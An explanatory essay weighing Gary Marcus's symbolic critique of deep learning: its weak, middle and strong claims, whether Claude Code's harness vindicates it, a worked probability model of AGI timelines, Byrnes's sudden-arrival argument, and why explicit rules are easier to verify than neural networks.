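# What the symbolic critique of deep learning implies for AI timelines and safety strategy

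## The critique and the three claims it can mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical connections, learns a task from data. It underlies today's large language models (LLMs), which companies train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and use tools. The symbolic critique is the argument that networks trained on data alone lack explicit operations over variables and rules, and that general intelligence needs such operations. Its best-known proponent is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University.

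People draw different conclusions from the critique. Some infer that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, is further off than AI companies suggest. Others expect future systems to be easier to verify because part of them will consist of readable rules. Still others think the pressing danger lies in unreliable systems already in use. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on which version of the critique people mean, and there are at least three.

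### A rule and a learner of examples

A program can reverse any list by repeatedly moving the last item to the end of a new list until the original is empty. These steps don't depend on what the items are or how many there are, so the program works on a shopping list, a million serial numbers, and lists its programmer never considered. A neural network could instead be trained on ten thousand lists of up to eight items, each paired with its reversal, by adjusting its connections until its answers match. It may have learned the rule, or it may have learned something that gives the same answers for up to eight items but fails at nine. Its score on the training examples would be the same in both cases.

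The program does this by symbol manipulation, which means applying a rule to variables whatever values they hold. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, names four ingredients: variables ("the last item"), instances (the word "plums"), bindings that temporarily tie an instance to a variable, and operations defined over the variables. Because an operation doesn't refer to any particular instance, it applies to all of them, including those nobody has tried.

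To show how a learner can fail, Marcus uses an even simpler rule, identity, which returns the number it is given. He describes a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, that was trained only on even numbers in binary, where every even number ends in 0. The network handled even numbers it had not seen before, but when given 1111 it typically answered 1110, because the rightmost digit had been 0 in every example. Adding layers or making them bigger did not help in the experiments Marcus published in 1998. The network was small and of an old design, and Marcus himself notes that such results depend heavily on how one encodes the problem. The example does not establish that a modern LLM must fail in the same way.

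In a newer example, Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports a 2026 Tufts University experiment with robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving stacked pieces between pegs. With three blocks, a system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely learned robot model. With four blocks, a version none of the systems had seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the learned models never completed the puzzle. A planner that works from explicit rules has an obvious advantage on a puzzle with a few simple rules, so the result doesn't show how often the same gap appears in messier work. Unlike these robot models, an LLM can also get around some problems by writing and running code, such as a one-line program to reverse a very long list, and much of the current dispute is about how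 to count that.

### What Marcus asked for

Marcus made the argument at book length in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), against researchers who hoped to explain the mind with networks without symbols. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he called the methods of the time data-hungry, shallow and brittle, and proposed keeping them as one tool among several. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" brought the critique to a wide audience. In a later post, he summed up the essay by saying that scaling LLMs alone would not reach AGI and that the field would have to bring in symbolic tools.

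The 2020 paper is the most specific about what he wants. Its first step is a hybrid architecture, in which networks do the learning and symbol manipulation handles abstractions. The next steps are large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, with basic frameworks for time, space and causality built in from the start, and machinery for reasoning over that knowledge. The last step is what he calls cognitive models, which are internal records of the people and things in a situation, their properties, and how these change.

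Marcus uses two arguments to get from "this network failed" to "intelligence needs symbols". The first is that people manipulate symbols. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could learn a pattern such as *la ta ta* and recognise it in syllables they had never heard. This shows at most that brains manipulate symbols, and a brain is itself a network. The second argument is that symbol manipulation is the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably. The lack of a known alternative is weaker evidence than it seems. Marcus himself recalls that the field had given up on deep learning in the early 2000s, shortly before it took off.

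He also aims for "robust" intelligence, which he calls a more modest goal than AGI. A robust system would apply what it knows as flexibly and dependably as an ordinary adult does. A system could conceivably do most intellectual work and still fail in odd cases, so an obstacle to robustness need not delay every capability forecasters care about.

### Weak, middle and strong

The weak claim is that a neural network alone is not enough for general intelligence. Many specialists agree. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, according to a November 2026 column in the Argentine news site Infobae. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* goes further and reports that most members thought a large amount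 of symbolic AI necessary. These are separate opinions, because someone can doubt that today's networks will scale to general intelligence and still expect a better kind of network to reach it.

"Alone" is also ambiguous, because a network might learn to manipulate symbols internally without an engineer building that in. Marcus allowed for this in 2020 and proposed looking inside a successful network to see whether its parts map onto variables, bindings and operations. He would count it as a victory for both symbols and networks if they do, and as a defeat for symbols if none of them do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who debated Marcus in 2019, bet that networks would achieve something like symbolic computation by quite different means. Neither benchmark scores nor the software surrounding a network can settle that bet.

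The middle claim is that networks joined to tools and programs are both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Researchers who study agents come closest to it. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop inside a harness, the conventional software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that an agent's behaviour depends on the tool interface, the loop and the memory as well as on the model. The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act* describes a similar argument by researchers at the University of Illinois, Meta and Stanford, who think the harness is the real bottleneck for autonomous systems. But getting an agent through a long task is a smaller goal than AGI, and the middle claim goes well beyond it by saying that these systems suffice for general intelligence. Marcus rejects that part of the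 claim. He wrote in 2020 that hybrids may be necessary for robust intelligence but are "surely not sufficient".

The strong claim is that an intelligent system needs structured models of the world, that engineers must build in the means of forming them, and that today's agents still lack such models. Marcus called the need for these models the most central claim of his 2020 paper. In one of its examples, GPT-2, an early LLM, was told that someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and it placed the clothes at "my mom's house". It correctly answered with a location but had kept no record of where the clothes were. In another example, Cyc, a symbolic system begun in 1984, could draw subtle inferences about who believed what, and when, in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into formal logic by hand. Marcus wanted a system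 that derives the model from the text by itself.

He does not think anyone has built one since. In a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he still lists as missing the abilities to build world models, reason about time and space, and induce structured representations from raw data. He expects them to take at least a decade. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents one small attempt, a 2026 program with no neural network that searches for short, readable programs that explain a set of examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. This is only a proof of concept for inducing explicit structure from data.

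Scott Alexander disputes the premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, arguing that people do not have clean world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when things go well. If he is right, a system could reach human level without a clean world model built in. It might also have human-like lapses, in which case Marcus's complaint about reliability would still hold even though his argument about AGI would not.

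### Whether Claude Code counts as confirmation

The argument over these claims now centres on one product, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The user describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it judges the task complete. Infobae reports that on 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the agent's source code, more than 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files. The leak exposed the harness around the model, but not the model itself.

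In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus called the product a "massive vindication" and described it as neurosymbolic, the usual term for a system that joins a neural network to explicit rules or programs. His main evidence was a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points and conditions nested twelve deep, which he took to be classical symbolic AI. At the World Science Festival he made the same argument about harnesses in general, saying that they consist of loops, conditionals and calls to Python interpreters, which he considered symbolic AI under another name.

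Critics on programmers' forums accused him of retreating. They said he had called LLMs the wrong approach for years, and now counted an LLM that calls a code interpreter as proof that he was right. The accusation is partly unfair. He had never proposed abandoning neural networks, and in 2020 he already counted Google Search and the Go program AlphaGo as hybrids, so Claude Code meets a standard he set years before. But that standard is low. He also observed in 2020 that symbolic code specifies and runs virtually every neural network. If ordinary software around a network makes the whole system neurosymbolic, then nearly every AI product ever made is neurosymbolic, and the weak claim is true by definition and can't help predict when AGI will arrive.

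The usual figure for how much of Claude Code is harness, 98.4%, comes from *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reports that about 1.6% of the codebase is AI decision logic and the rest is operational infrastructure. The paper credits this estimate to "community analysis" of the extracted source, but Semafor's *Research pulls back curtain on Claude* presents it as the paper's own. A bigger problem with using the figure as evidence for symbols is that it excludes the neural network, because the code calls the Claude model as an outside service. The ratio describes how the surrounding software is divided, not how much of the work that software does. The software's size still matters to anyone who hopes to check the system, since it runs to half a million lines.

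The study's findings about the code are awkward for Marcus. Liu and colleagues describe a simple loop at the core of Claude Code that calls the model, runs the tools it requests, and repeats. The model reasons about what to do next, and the harness checks permissions and executes the action. Unlike some rival frameworks, the harness doesn't impose an explicit planning graph on the model. Marcus has described the hybrids he favours as using networks for pattern recognition and classical techniques to help with planning and reasoning, whereas in Claude Code the network does the planning. The agent still relies on symbolic tools whenever it runs a program or a test, but it chooses when to use them.

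Whether the harness explains the performance is a separate, empirical question. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, whose sizes span three orders of magnitude, and finds that the sophistication of the loop does not predict benchmark results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, Mini-SWE-Agent scored a little over 74% with a minimal loop, OpenHands scored 77.6% with far more elaborate machinery, and Claude Code scored 72.7%. The agents' developers reported these scores themselves, so the comparison is rough.

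ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that models have never seen, allows a cleaner comparison. Since September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation has tested models under both a minimal harness, which is the same for all of them, and a harness adapted to the memory features each company designed for its own model. Infobae reports that in November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% under the first and 99.1% under the second, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79.3% and 97.7%. So the harness matters a good deal. But the best score under the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, and since that harness did not change, the rise must come from the models. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that with each new model his team deletes instructions and code it no longer needs. Apart from the visual interface, he said, almost everything left is security, permissions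 and automatic checks. On his account, capability is moving into the network, and the remaining rules mostly serve to control it.

Claude Code therefore gives limited support to the first half of the middle claim, that a network does better with programs around it. A hybrid's success does not show that a network alone would have stalled. Nor is it evidence for the strong claim, as Marcus more or less concedes when he calls neurosymbolic AI only the starting point of his 2020 programme. In the interview that prompted the Infobae column, he dismisses the current additions as "patches" and wants the field to start again from zero. Claude Code can be both a vindication and a patch, but only if it vindicates only the first of his four steps.

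### The argument for adding more symbols, and against

Belle and Marcus (2026) make the current scholarly case in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They argue that the field needs more than scaling, point to large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning, and conclude that neurosymbolic methods are the most promising path, especially for applications that require structured knowledge, explainability and trust. This is a comparative judgement, much weaker than a claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary. They also describe neurosymbolic AI as a "broad church", which makes it hard to credit its successes to any one idea.

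Some of the supporting results are impressive in themselves. Scientific American cites Jiayuan Mao, whose system uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about how they relate. She says a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on that task, while hers needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

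Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the whole direction is probably a mistake. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" finds that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the domain. He told Nature, in the article Scientific American reprinted, that the lesson still holds. Marcus answers that Sutton's cases come from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, where the rules and goals stay fixed, whereas common sense is open-ended. Others point out that Stockfish, the best chess program, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

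Sutton's objection does not apply equally to the three claims. He objects to hand-crafted knowledge, and he counts search among the methods that win. An LLM that writes and runs its own program relies on very little knowledge that an engineer put there, so his objection mostly doesn't apply to the middle claim. The strong claim involves built-in frameworks for time, space and causality, which are exactly what he warns against. Cyc supports his case, since even Marcus writes that its payoff has not been compelling.

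Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The usual technical reason for such a view is that a network learns through many tiny corrections to its connections, each computed from how a small change would alter the error. A rule that is either true or false can't be changed slightly, so there is no such effect to measure. Agents avoid this problem because the Python interpreter is separate from the network and doesn't need to be trained. A system that had to learn its own structured models from raw data would face the problem directly.

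Each of the three conclusions people draw from the critique depends on a particular claim, and usually on a further premise.

| Claim | AGI arrives later | People can verify the system | Unreliable AI is a present danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: a network alone is not enough | Not by itself; the missing part may already be at hand | No; the claim leaves open what the missing part is | Only where people rely on a network without outside checks |
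| Middle: networks with tools and programs are needed and suffice | No; the parts already exist, which if anything favours an earlier date | In part; people can in principle check the programs, but not the network's judgement | Where the surrounding programs are missing or poor |
| Strong: structured world models must be built in, and today's agents lack them | Yes, unless someone soon finds out how to build them | Perhaps, for future systems whose models are both readable and correct | Yes, if people use today's agents widely for work that matters |

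## If the critique is right, how much later does general AI arrive?

The symbolic critique does not include a timeline. Even if today's networks lack something, concluding that AGI is a long way off requires an estimate of how long it will take to supply what is missing, and people often skip that step. Scott Alexander criticizes this omission in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He responds to the argument that LLMs can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too distant to worry about. The usual answer is that LLMs can become AGI. Alexander thinks the conclusion doesn't follow even if they can't, because how distant AGI is depends on how much of a new paradigm it needs.

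### Search, engineering and scaling

Suppose AGI does need an ingredient that today's systems lack. Someone has to find it, someone has to turn it into a method that works outside a demonstration, and someone has to build it at the size that general intelligence requires. The waiting time is then a sum:

time to AGI = time to find the ingredient + time to make it work + time to scale it up

Alexander's list of landmarks on the road to today's LLMs shows how much these times can vary. It starts with neural networks in the 1950s and the multilayer perceptron in 1967, but doesn't reach modern deep learning until 2010, so people had the basic idea for decades before they got it to work well. The later landmarks are closer together. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, came in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in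 2024. A missing ingredient on the scale of step-by-step reasoning might delay general AI by two years, and one on the scale of deep learning might delay it by forty. Past gaps are a poor guide to future ones because far more people and money now go into the work, but they do show how wide the range of possible delays is.

If the middle claim is right, and networks joined to tools and programs are enough, the search and the engineering should take almost no more time, because companies already sell such hybrids. Only scaling remains, and companies would be paying for that anyway. So someone who thinks Claude Code vindicates the critique can't also cite it as a reason to expect a long wait. Expecting a long wait requires something like the strong claim, under which nobody yet knows how to make a system derive structured models of the world from raw data.

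Even under the strong claim, the delay may be shorter than the sum suggests, because the search for the missing ingredient runs alongside the other work. The ingredient delays AGI only if it is ready after everything else. Suppose AGI also needs six more years of progress on cost, memory and chips. If someone finds the ingredient in three years and makes it work in two more, it causes no delay.

How long the search will take is mostly guesswork. Critics of LLMs don't agree on what they are looking for. Marcus wants structured world models. AAAI (2025), a panel report on the field from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, claims in its chapter on embodied AI that an agent can acquire common sense only by interacting with the world. Richard Sutton thinks building in human knowledge is a mistake, yet he has praised Marcus for his long criticism of LLMs, according to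 R&D World. This disagreement suggests that the answer isn't obvious, but it also means that several groups are trying different approaches, and only one has to succeed.

A long record of failure does not show that the search has decades left. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, concedes that valuable technologies rarely turn up many years after they became possible, but he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It has long carried a million-dollar prize, yet its proof might turn out to be short. A simple idea can still be hard to find, so its arrival date is hard to predict in either direction.

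### Combining the two possibilities

Nobody knows for certain whether the critique is right, so a forecast has to cover both cases. Let p be the probability that it is right. Let F_right(t) be the chance that AGI arrives by year t if it is right, and F_wrong(t) the chance if it is wrong. Then the overall chance is

P(by t) = p F_right(t) + (1 − p) F_wrong(t)

As an invented example, say F_right is 0.10 and F_wrong is 0.60 for some year. Someone who gives the critique even odds of being right should then put the probability of AGI by that year at 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35. Someone who is 80% sure the critique is right should still put it at 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20, and more than half of that (0.12) comes from the possibility that the critique is wrong.

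The answer is just as sensitive to F_right. The table keeps F_wrong at 0.60 and compares a missing ingredient that is hard to find with one that is easy, again with invented numbers.

| Probability that the critique is right | Chance of AGI by year t if the ingredient is hard to find (F_right = 0.10) | Chance of AGI by year t if it is easy to find (F_right = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
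| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the right-hand column, going from doubt to certainty about the critique lowers the chance by only 16 percentage points. Two people's timelines can be close or far apart whether or not they agree that LLMs lack symbols. The estimate also depends on which claim p refers to. The weak claim deserves a high p, but its F_right may be close to F_wrong, since the missing part may already be available.

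A reply to Byrnes on the forum where he published his argument comes close to estimating F_right. The writer put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if current progress fizzles, depending on how it fizzles. Progress could also fizzle for lack of money or data, so this isn't quite the chance of AGI if Marcus is right. But it is the relevant kind of estimate, and people who infer long timelines from the critique seldom give one.

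The formula can also be used in reverse, to update confidence in the critique if AGI has not arrived. With even odds at the start and the same invented inputs, the chance of reaching year t without AGI is 0.65, and 0.45 of that comes from worlds in which the critique is right. If year t passes without AGI, confidence in the critique should therefore rise from 0.50 to about 0.69. A single year without AGI would raise it much less.

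In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* (2026), Josh Marshall compares AI researchers' probabilities of extinction to a late-night dorm-room conversation and says the researchers have no framework for assigning them. The same could be said of any value of p. But someone who says that AGI is too far off to plan for has already assumed a low F_right and a high p, and writing the numbers down at least lets other people dispute them.

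### What the critics themselves expect

Marcus rarely gives dates, and the ones he gives aren't very late. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had expected AGI in five to ten years, but a couple of months later he predicted it for 2030, give or take a year. According to *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium*, from the AGI Friday newsletter, Marcus responded that Hassabis had been right the first time. The newsletter's author was surprised that this made Marcus's timeline shorter than his own, at least at the upper end.

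That report is second-hand, and in it Marcus sides with one of Hassabis's forecasts over the other rather than making his own. It also fits badly with the 2026 Antithesis interview, in which Marcus expected the missing abilities to take at least a decade, so the two statements agree only at ten years. Still, neither statement puts general AI off until the next century.

Marcus's other recent statements are about the present. In an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society, which R&D World covered, he said that society was betting about a trillion dollars on the premise that AGI is close. He also suggested that AGI might not be the right goal for now, and praised AlphaFold 3, a specialised system that predicts molecular structures. Two months later he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI because they let people think about what a world with AGI would be like (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs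 are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*). The phrase implies that he expects AGI eventually, but he didn't say when.

Marcus's disagreement with Jacob Coxon in September 2026 follows the same pattern. On 8 September, Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on X that AI could kill people on a vast scale. The post drew more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. Talking Points Memo quotes Marcus as disagreeing with Coxon "around timing" and accusing him of exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. But Marcus also called the account plausible and said the thinking it revealed at the two companies was dangerous. He added that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields where they expect the catastrophe to originate. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it is unrelated to the symbolic critique and would apply equally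 if LLMs could become AGI tomorrow.

Part of the disagreement between Marcus and the AI companies is over what AGI means. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use the term to mean robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that others have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. They also refuse to judge by behaviour alone, because quite different processes can produce similar outputs. In one study they cite, LLMs often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident answers when people withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

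That may be the right way to use the word, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to prepare, because a system that did most office work would have large effects even if it did not meet this definition.

Others define AGI very differently, so their dates differ too. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though he thought its abilities would still be uneven. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, but he meant an agent that builds an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Byrnes also uses a billion-dollar threshold, but his is for an AI that can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help.

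| Forecaster | Forecast | What would count as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Already here | An agent that makes a briefly successful billion-dollar app |
| Brockman | Within a couple of years of 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer, with uneven skill |
| Hassabis | 2030, give or take a year; earlier, five to ten years | The newsletter gives no definition |
| Marcus | Agreed with Hassabis's earlier five to ten years | Robust, flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations |
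| Byrnes | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 | Founding and growing a large company without human help |

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, shares much of Marcus's view of LLMs. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (reprinted in Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, 2026). He argued that LLMs are a dead end for AGI and had drawn money away from other approaches. His estimate doesn't give an arrival date, but if he is right, the missing ingredient hasn't been found yet partly because too few people were looking for it. The search could then speed up as soon as funders changed their minds.

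### What the AAAI survey asked

The AAAI survey is the usual evidence that most researchers side with the critics. It accompanied the panel report, which 24 researchers led by then AAAI president Francesca Rossi worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The 76% who doubted that scaling would produce AGI had answered either "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The question covered current AI approaches in general, although people often cite the result as a verdict on LLMs.

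The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in academia, 19% worked for companies, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people. Only 31% took the questions on embodied AI, for instance, and AAAI warns that this group selected itself. Academics also have less contact with the most advanced models than company researchers do, because universities can't afford to develop them, but they have less financial stake in the success of scaling.

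The result's main limitation for timelines is that the question wasn't about time. A researcher who expected a small fix within two years and one who expected nothing before 2080 could both answer "very unlikely". The result therefore supports a fairly high p for the weak claim but gives no information about F_right. The answers also predate the systems of 2026. Despite the doubts about scaling, 77% of respondents in the same survey put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

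### Whether a later arrival is a safer one

If the ingredient is hard to find and AGI comes in twenty years, there would be more time to work out how to control such systems and to pass laws. One reader of Byrnes's post argued that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone has very short timelines. If LLMs won't scale to AGI, he saw no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years, which he described as "a big sigh of relief".

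Byrnes agrees that a later arrival is better, other things being equal, but he thinks it will be sudden. Like Marcus, he believes that LLMs will never reach AGI, though for different reasons. He thinks they lack a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Humans produced farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, which is compact enough for the genome to specify. He concludes that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists and that somebody will eventually find it.

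Byrnes also argues that a different learning algorithm needn't follow the relation between computing and performance that researchers have measured for LLMs. He guesses that human-level AGI could run on a single gaming graphics card, and could even learn everything from scratch on one. In that case, training would take about a thousandth of the computing that companies were using to train LLMs in 2022.

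The suddenness comes from how such a system would learn. LLMs become useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. For most of its development it would be worse than LLMs at everything people pay for, so it would attract little money or attention. By the time it could do anything impressive that LLMs can't, it would be nearly finished. Byrnes estimates that getting from that point to an AI far better than people in essentially every field would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, over zero to two calendar years. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as implying millions of person-years for the same stretch.

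If he is right, much current preparation would be misdirected. Governments could monitor every large data centre and still miss a small group with a few chips. Testers might have no early products to study, because the developers would need little revenue and would do better to spend their time improving the system. He expects tens of thousands of groups or people to be able to train such a system once the method is known.

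People sometimes summarise this argument as saying that the later the discovery comes, the more chips will be available for it. In Byrnes's version, the discovery itself barely needs those chips. They matter afterwards, because he expects there to be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. The version in which the discovery does need them is easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on his guess about a gaming card. If a new method needed a great deal of computing, existing data centres would shorten the scaling stage from years of construction to the time needed to adapt the software. This assumes that the method suits the chips in those data centres, which are good at doing the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once. A search through branching symbolic rules might not suit them, and reworking it could take years.

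The most detailed reply to Byrnes accepts that a new paradigm might appear but disputes how quickly it would advance. It argues that someone will build a weaker version first and probably combine it with LLMs, which would smooth the transition. That version will also run on a large cluster before anyone can run it on a gaming card. On this view, a system that automates big parts of AI research would come more than a year before a superintelligence that runs on such modest hardware. The reply also points out that a short guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet developing one took years. Even in Go, progress from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best player probably took 30 to 300 times more computing.

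Another reader argued that the brain probably combines many separate improvements, because natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. Engineers who discovered these improvements one at a time would pass through several stages of partly capable AI. Someone else objected that this needn't be true of copying a finished design. The modern steam engine developed from simpler engines, but a copy of it may do nothing until the last part is in place. Byrnes answered that partial versions would certainly exist, but none would do anything LLMs can't until the work was almost complete.

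The writer also replied to the reader who felt relieved, pointing to falling costs. In 2025, a training run with roughly as much computing as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and the writer expected this to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Small groups could then run many experiments at that scale. The estimate of around 20% within a decade comes from this exchange. It is based partly on the lifetime comparison and partly on the far larger amount of computing that evolution may represent.

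Byrnes's numbers are the weakest part of his case. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that its most controversial claims, such as the sudden arrival from a small group, rest only on his intuition. Byrnes himself describes the figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess. Another commenter, who has modelled parts of the brain below the cortex, suspected that AGI would look like an LLM with some extra parts. If so, the delay would be shorter and the surprise smaller.

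But even if Byrnes's exact figures are wrong, the argument makes delay less reassuring. Steady progress to AGI through LLMs gives warnings, because each model is a little more capable than the last and millions of people use it. A discovery after years of disappointment may come without those warnings. How far this applies to Marcus's proposals depends on what the missing ingredient turns out to be. If engineers had to write down large amounts of knowledge by hand, as they did for Cyc, the work would be slow and hard to miss. A method that could induce structure from data with little compute would be closer to what Byrnes fears. Case and Danger's puzzle-solving program, which uses very little compute, is nowhere near AGI, but it shows that this kind of research doesn't need a data centre.

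Marcus predicts that AGI needs something new, but he also urges the field to find it, and each success would shorten the delay that his critique seems to imply. This is awkward for anyone who accepts the critique and wants more time. Byrnes complains that researchers trying to replace LLMs often present their work as a contribution to safety, under names such as robustness, controllability and interpretability. He thinks they are sincere but are doing the most dangerous research of all.

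### If the money runs out

AGI could also come later because investors stop funding it. If enough of them shared Marcus's view of the trillion-dollar bet, companies might cancel data centres and train fewer large models. This could happen even if the critique were wrong, since investors can lose patience with a method that would have worked.

A collapse would delay AGI most if scaling was going to succeed. If the critique is right, the effect is less clear. Research in general would have less money, but on Chollet's account LLMs have been taking resources from the alternatives, and some of the people and chips would become available for other work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a collapse halves F_wrong from 0.60 to 0.30 and raises F_right from 0.10 to 0.15. Someone who gives the critique a 50% chance of being right would lower their estimate of the chance of AGI by year t from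 0.35 to about 0.23, while someone who gives it 80% would lower theirs only from 0.20 to 0.18. So people who are confident in the critique, who are also the most inclined to predict a collapse, have the least reason to expect it to delay AGI much.

Safety work would suffer too. AI companies pay for their own safety teams and would have less to spend on them. Past downturns suggest that interest in safety would also fall. AAAI says that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and that the field learned from them to avoid speculating about the future. Outsiders, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, took over the question of what very capable AI might do. Byrnes says the public ignored decades of warnings and started to listen only when it could see LLMs for itself, so a crash that discredited LLMs could also discredit the warnings.

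The safety work that survived a funding collapse might also be aimed at the wrong kind of system. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance assume a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence. Some of their work, such as safety research that doesn't depend on LLMs, would carry over to a different kind of system. Limits on giant data centres would not help much if the next method didn't need them. A funding collapse might therefore delay general AI by several years while removing much of the money and attention that could have put those years to use, and leaving the chips in place for whoever found the next method.

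## How explicit rules and programs make an AI system checkable

Many critics of LLMs expect the next AI method to be safer, whoever finds it, because part of it would consist of rules and programs that people can inspect. This hope doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, since it applies to a shop's refund assistant as much as to a very capable future system. Some engineers already build hybrid systems for this reason.

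### Why a rule is easier to check than a network

In the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle from the Tufts experiment, a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, describe a robot system that learns such rules from demonstrations. With plainer names for the variables, its rule for this game is:

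MOVE a disk from a source to a target

- Conditions: the disk is clear, the target is clear, the disk is on the source, and the target is bigger than the disk.
- Effects: the disk is on the target and no longer on the source, the source is clear, and the target is not.

Anyone who knows the game can read this rule and confirm that it forbids illegal moves, provided that pegs count as bigger than every disk. The rule names no particular disk, so it should hold for towers of any height. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, tested a similar rule that their program had derived from a map of the positions and moves in the three-disk game. The rule also worked with four disks and with four pegs.

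A neural network that plays the same game stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can look through them and find the condition "bigger than". Researchers are trying to interpret networks, but for now the usual way to find out whether a network would ever put a large disk on a small one is to watch it play. Both rules above were also learned, so a checkable system can learn its knowledge instead of having people write it by hand, but it must express that knowledge in a form with an exact meaning.

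Exact meaning also makes formal verification possible, which is a machine-checked proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a written specification. Unlike testing, such a proof covers every input, including those nobody has tried. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) explains why this matters for security, where the worst faults tend to appear only under long chains of unusual conditions. An AI tester that finds no way to break into a program may not have reached the right conditions, and an attacker with a better model may reach them next year.

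Researchers can verify some properties of a neural network, such as bounds on its behaviour, but the methods often need simplifying assumptions or a great deal of computing (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026, *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*). People can read explicit rules directly but may still misread them badly, and software can help by calculating what the rules mean. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the rules that decide who may do what in a cloud computing system. When people reviewed a change to such rules, they got the hardest part right 39% of the time. With a tool that works out which requests the rules allow and summarises them in readable form, they got it right 93% of the time.

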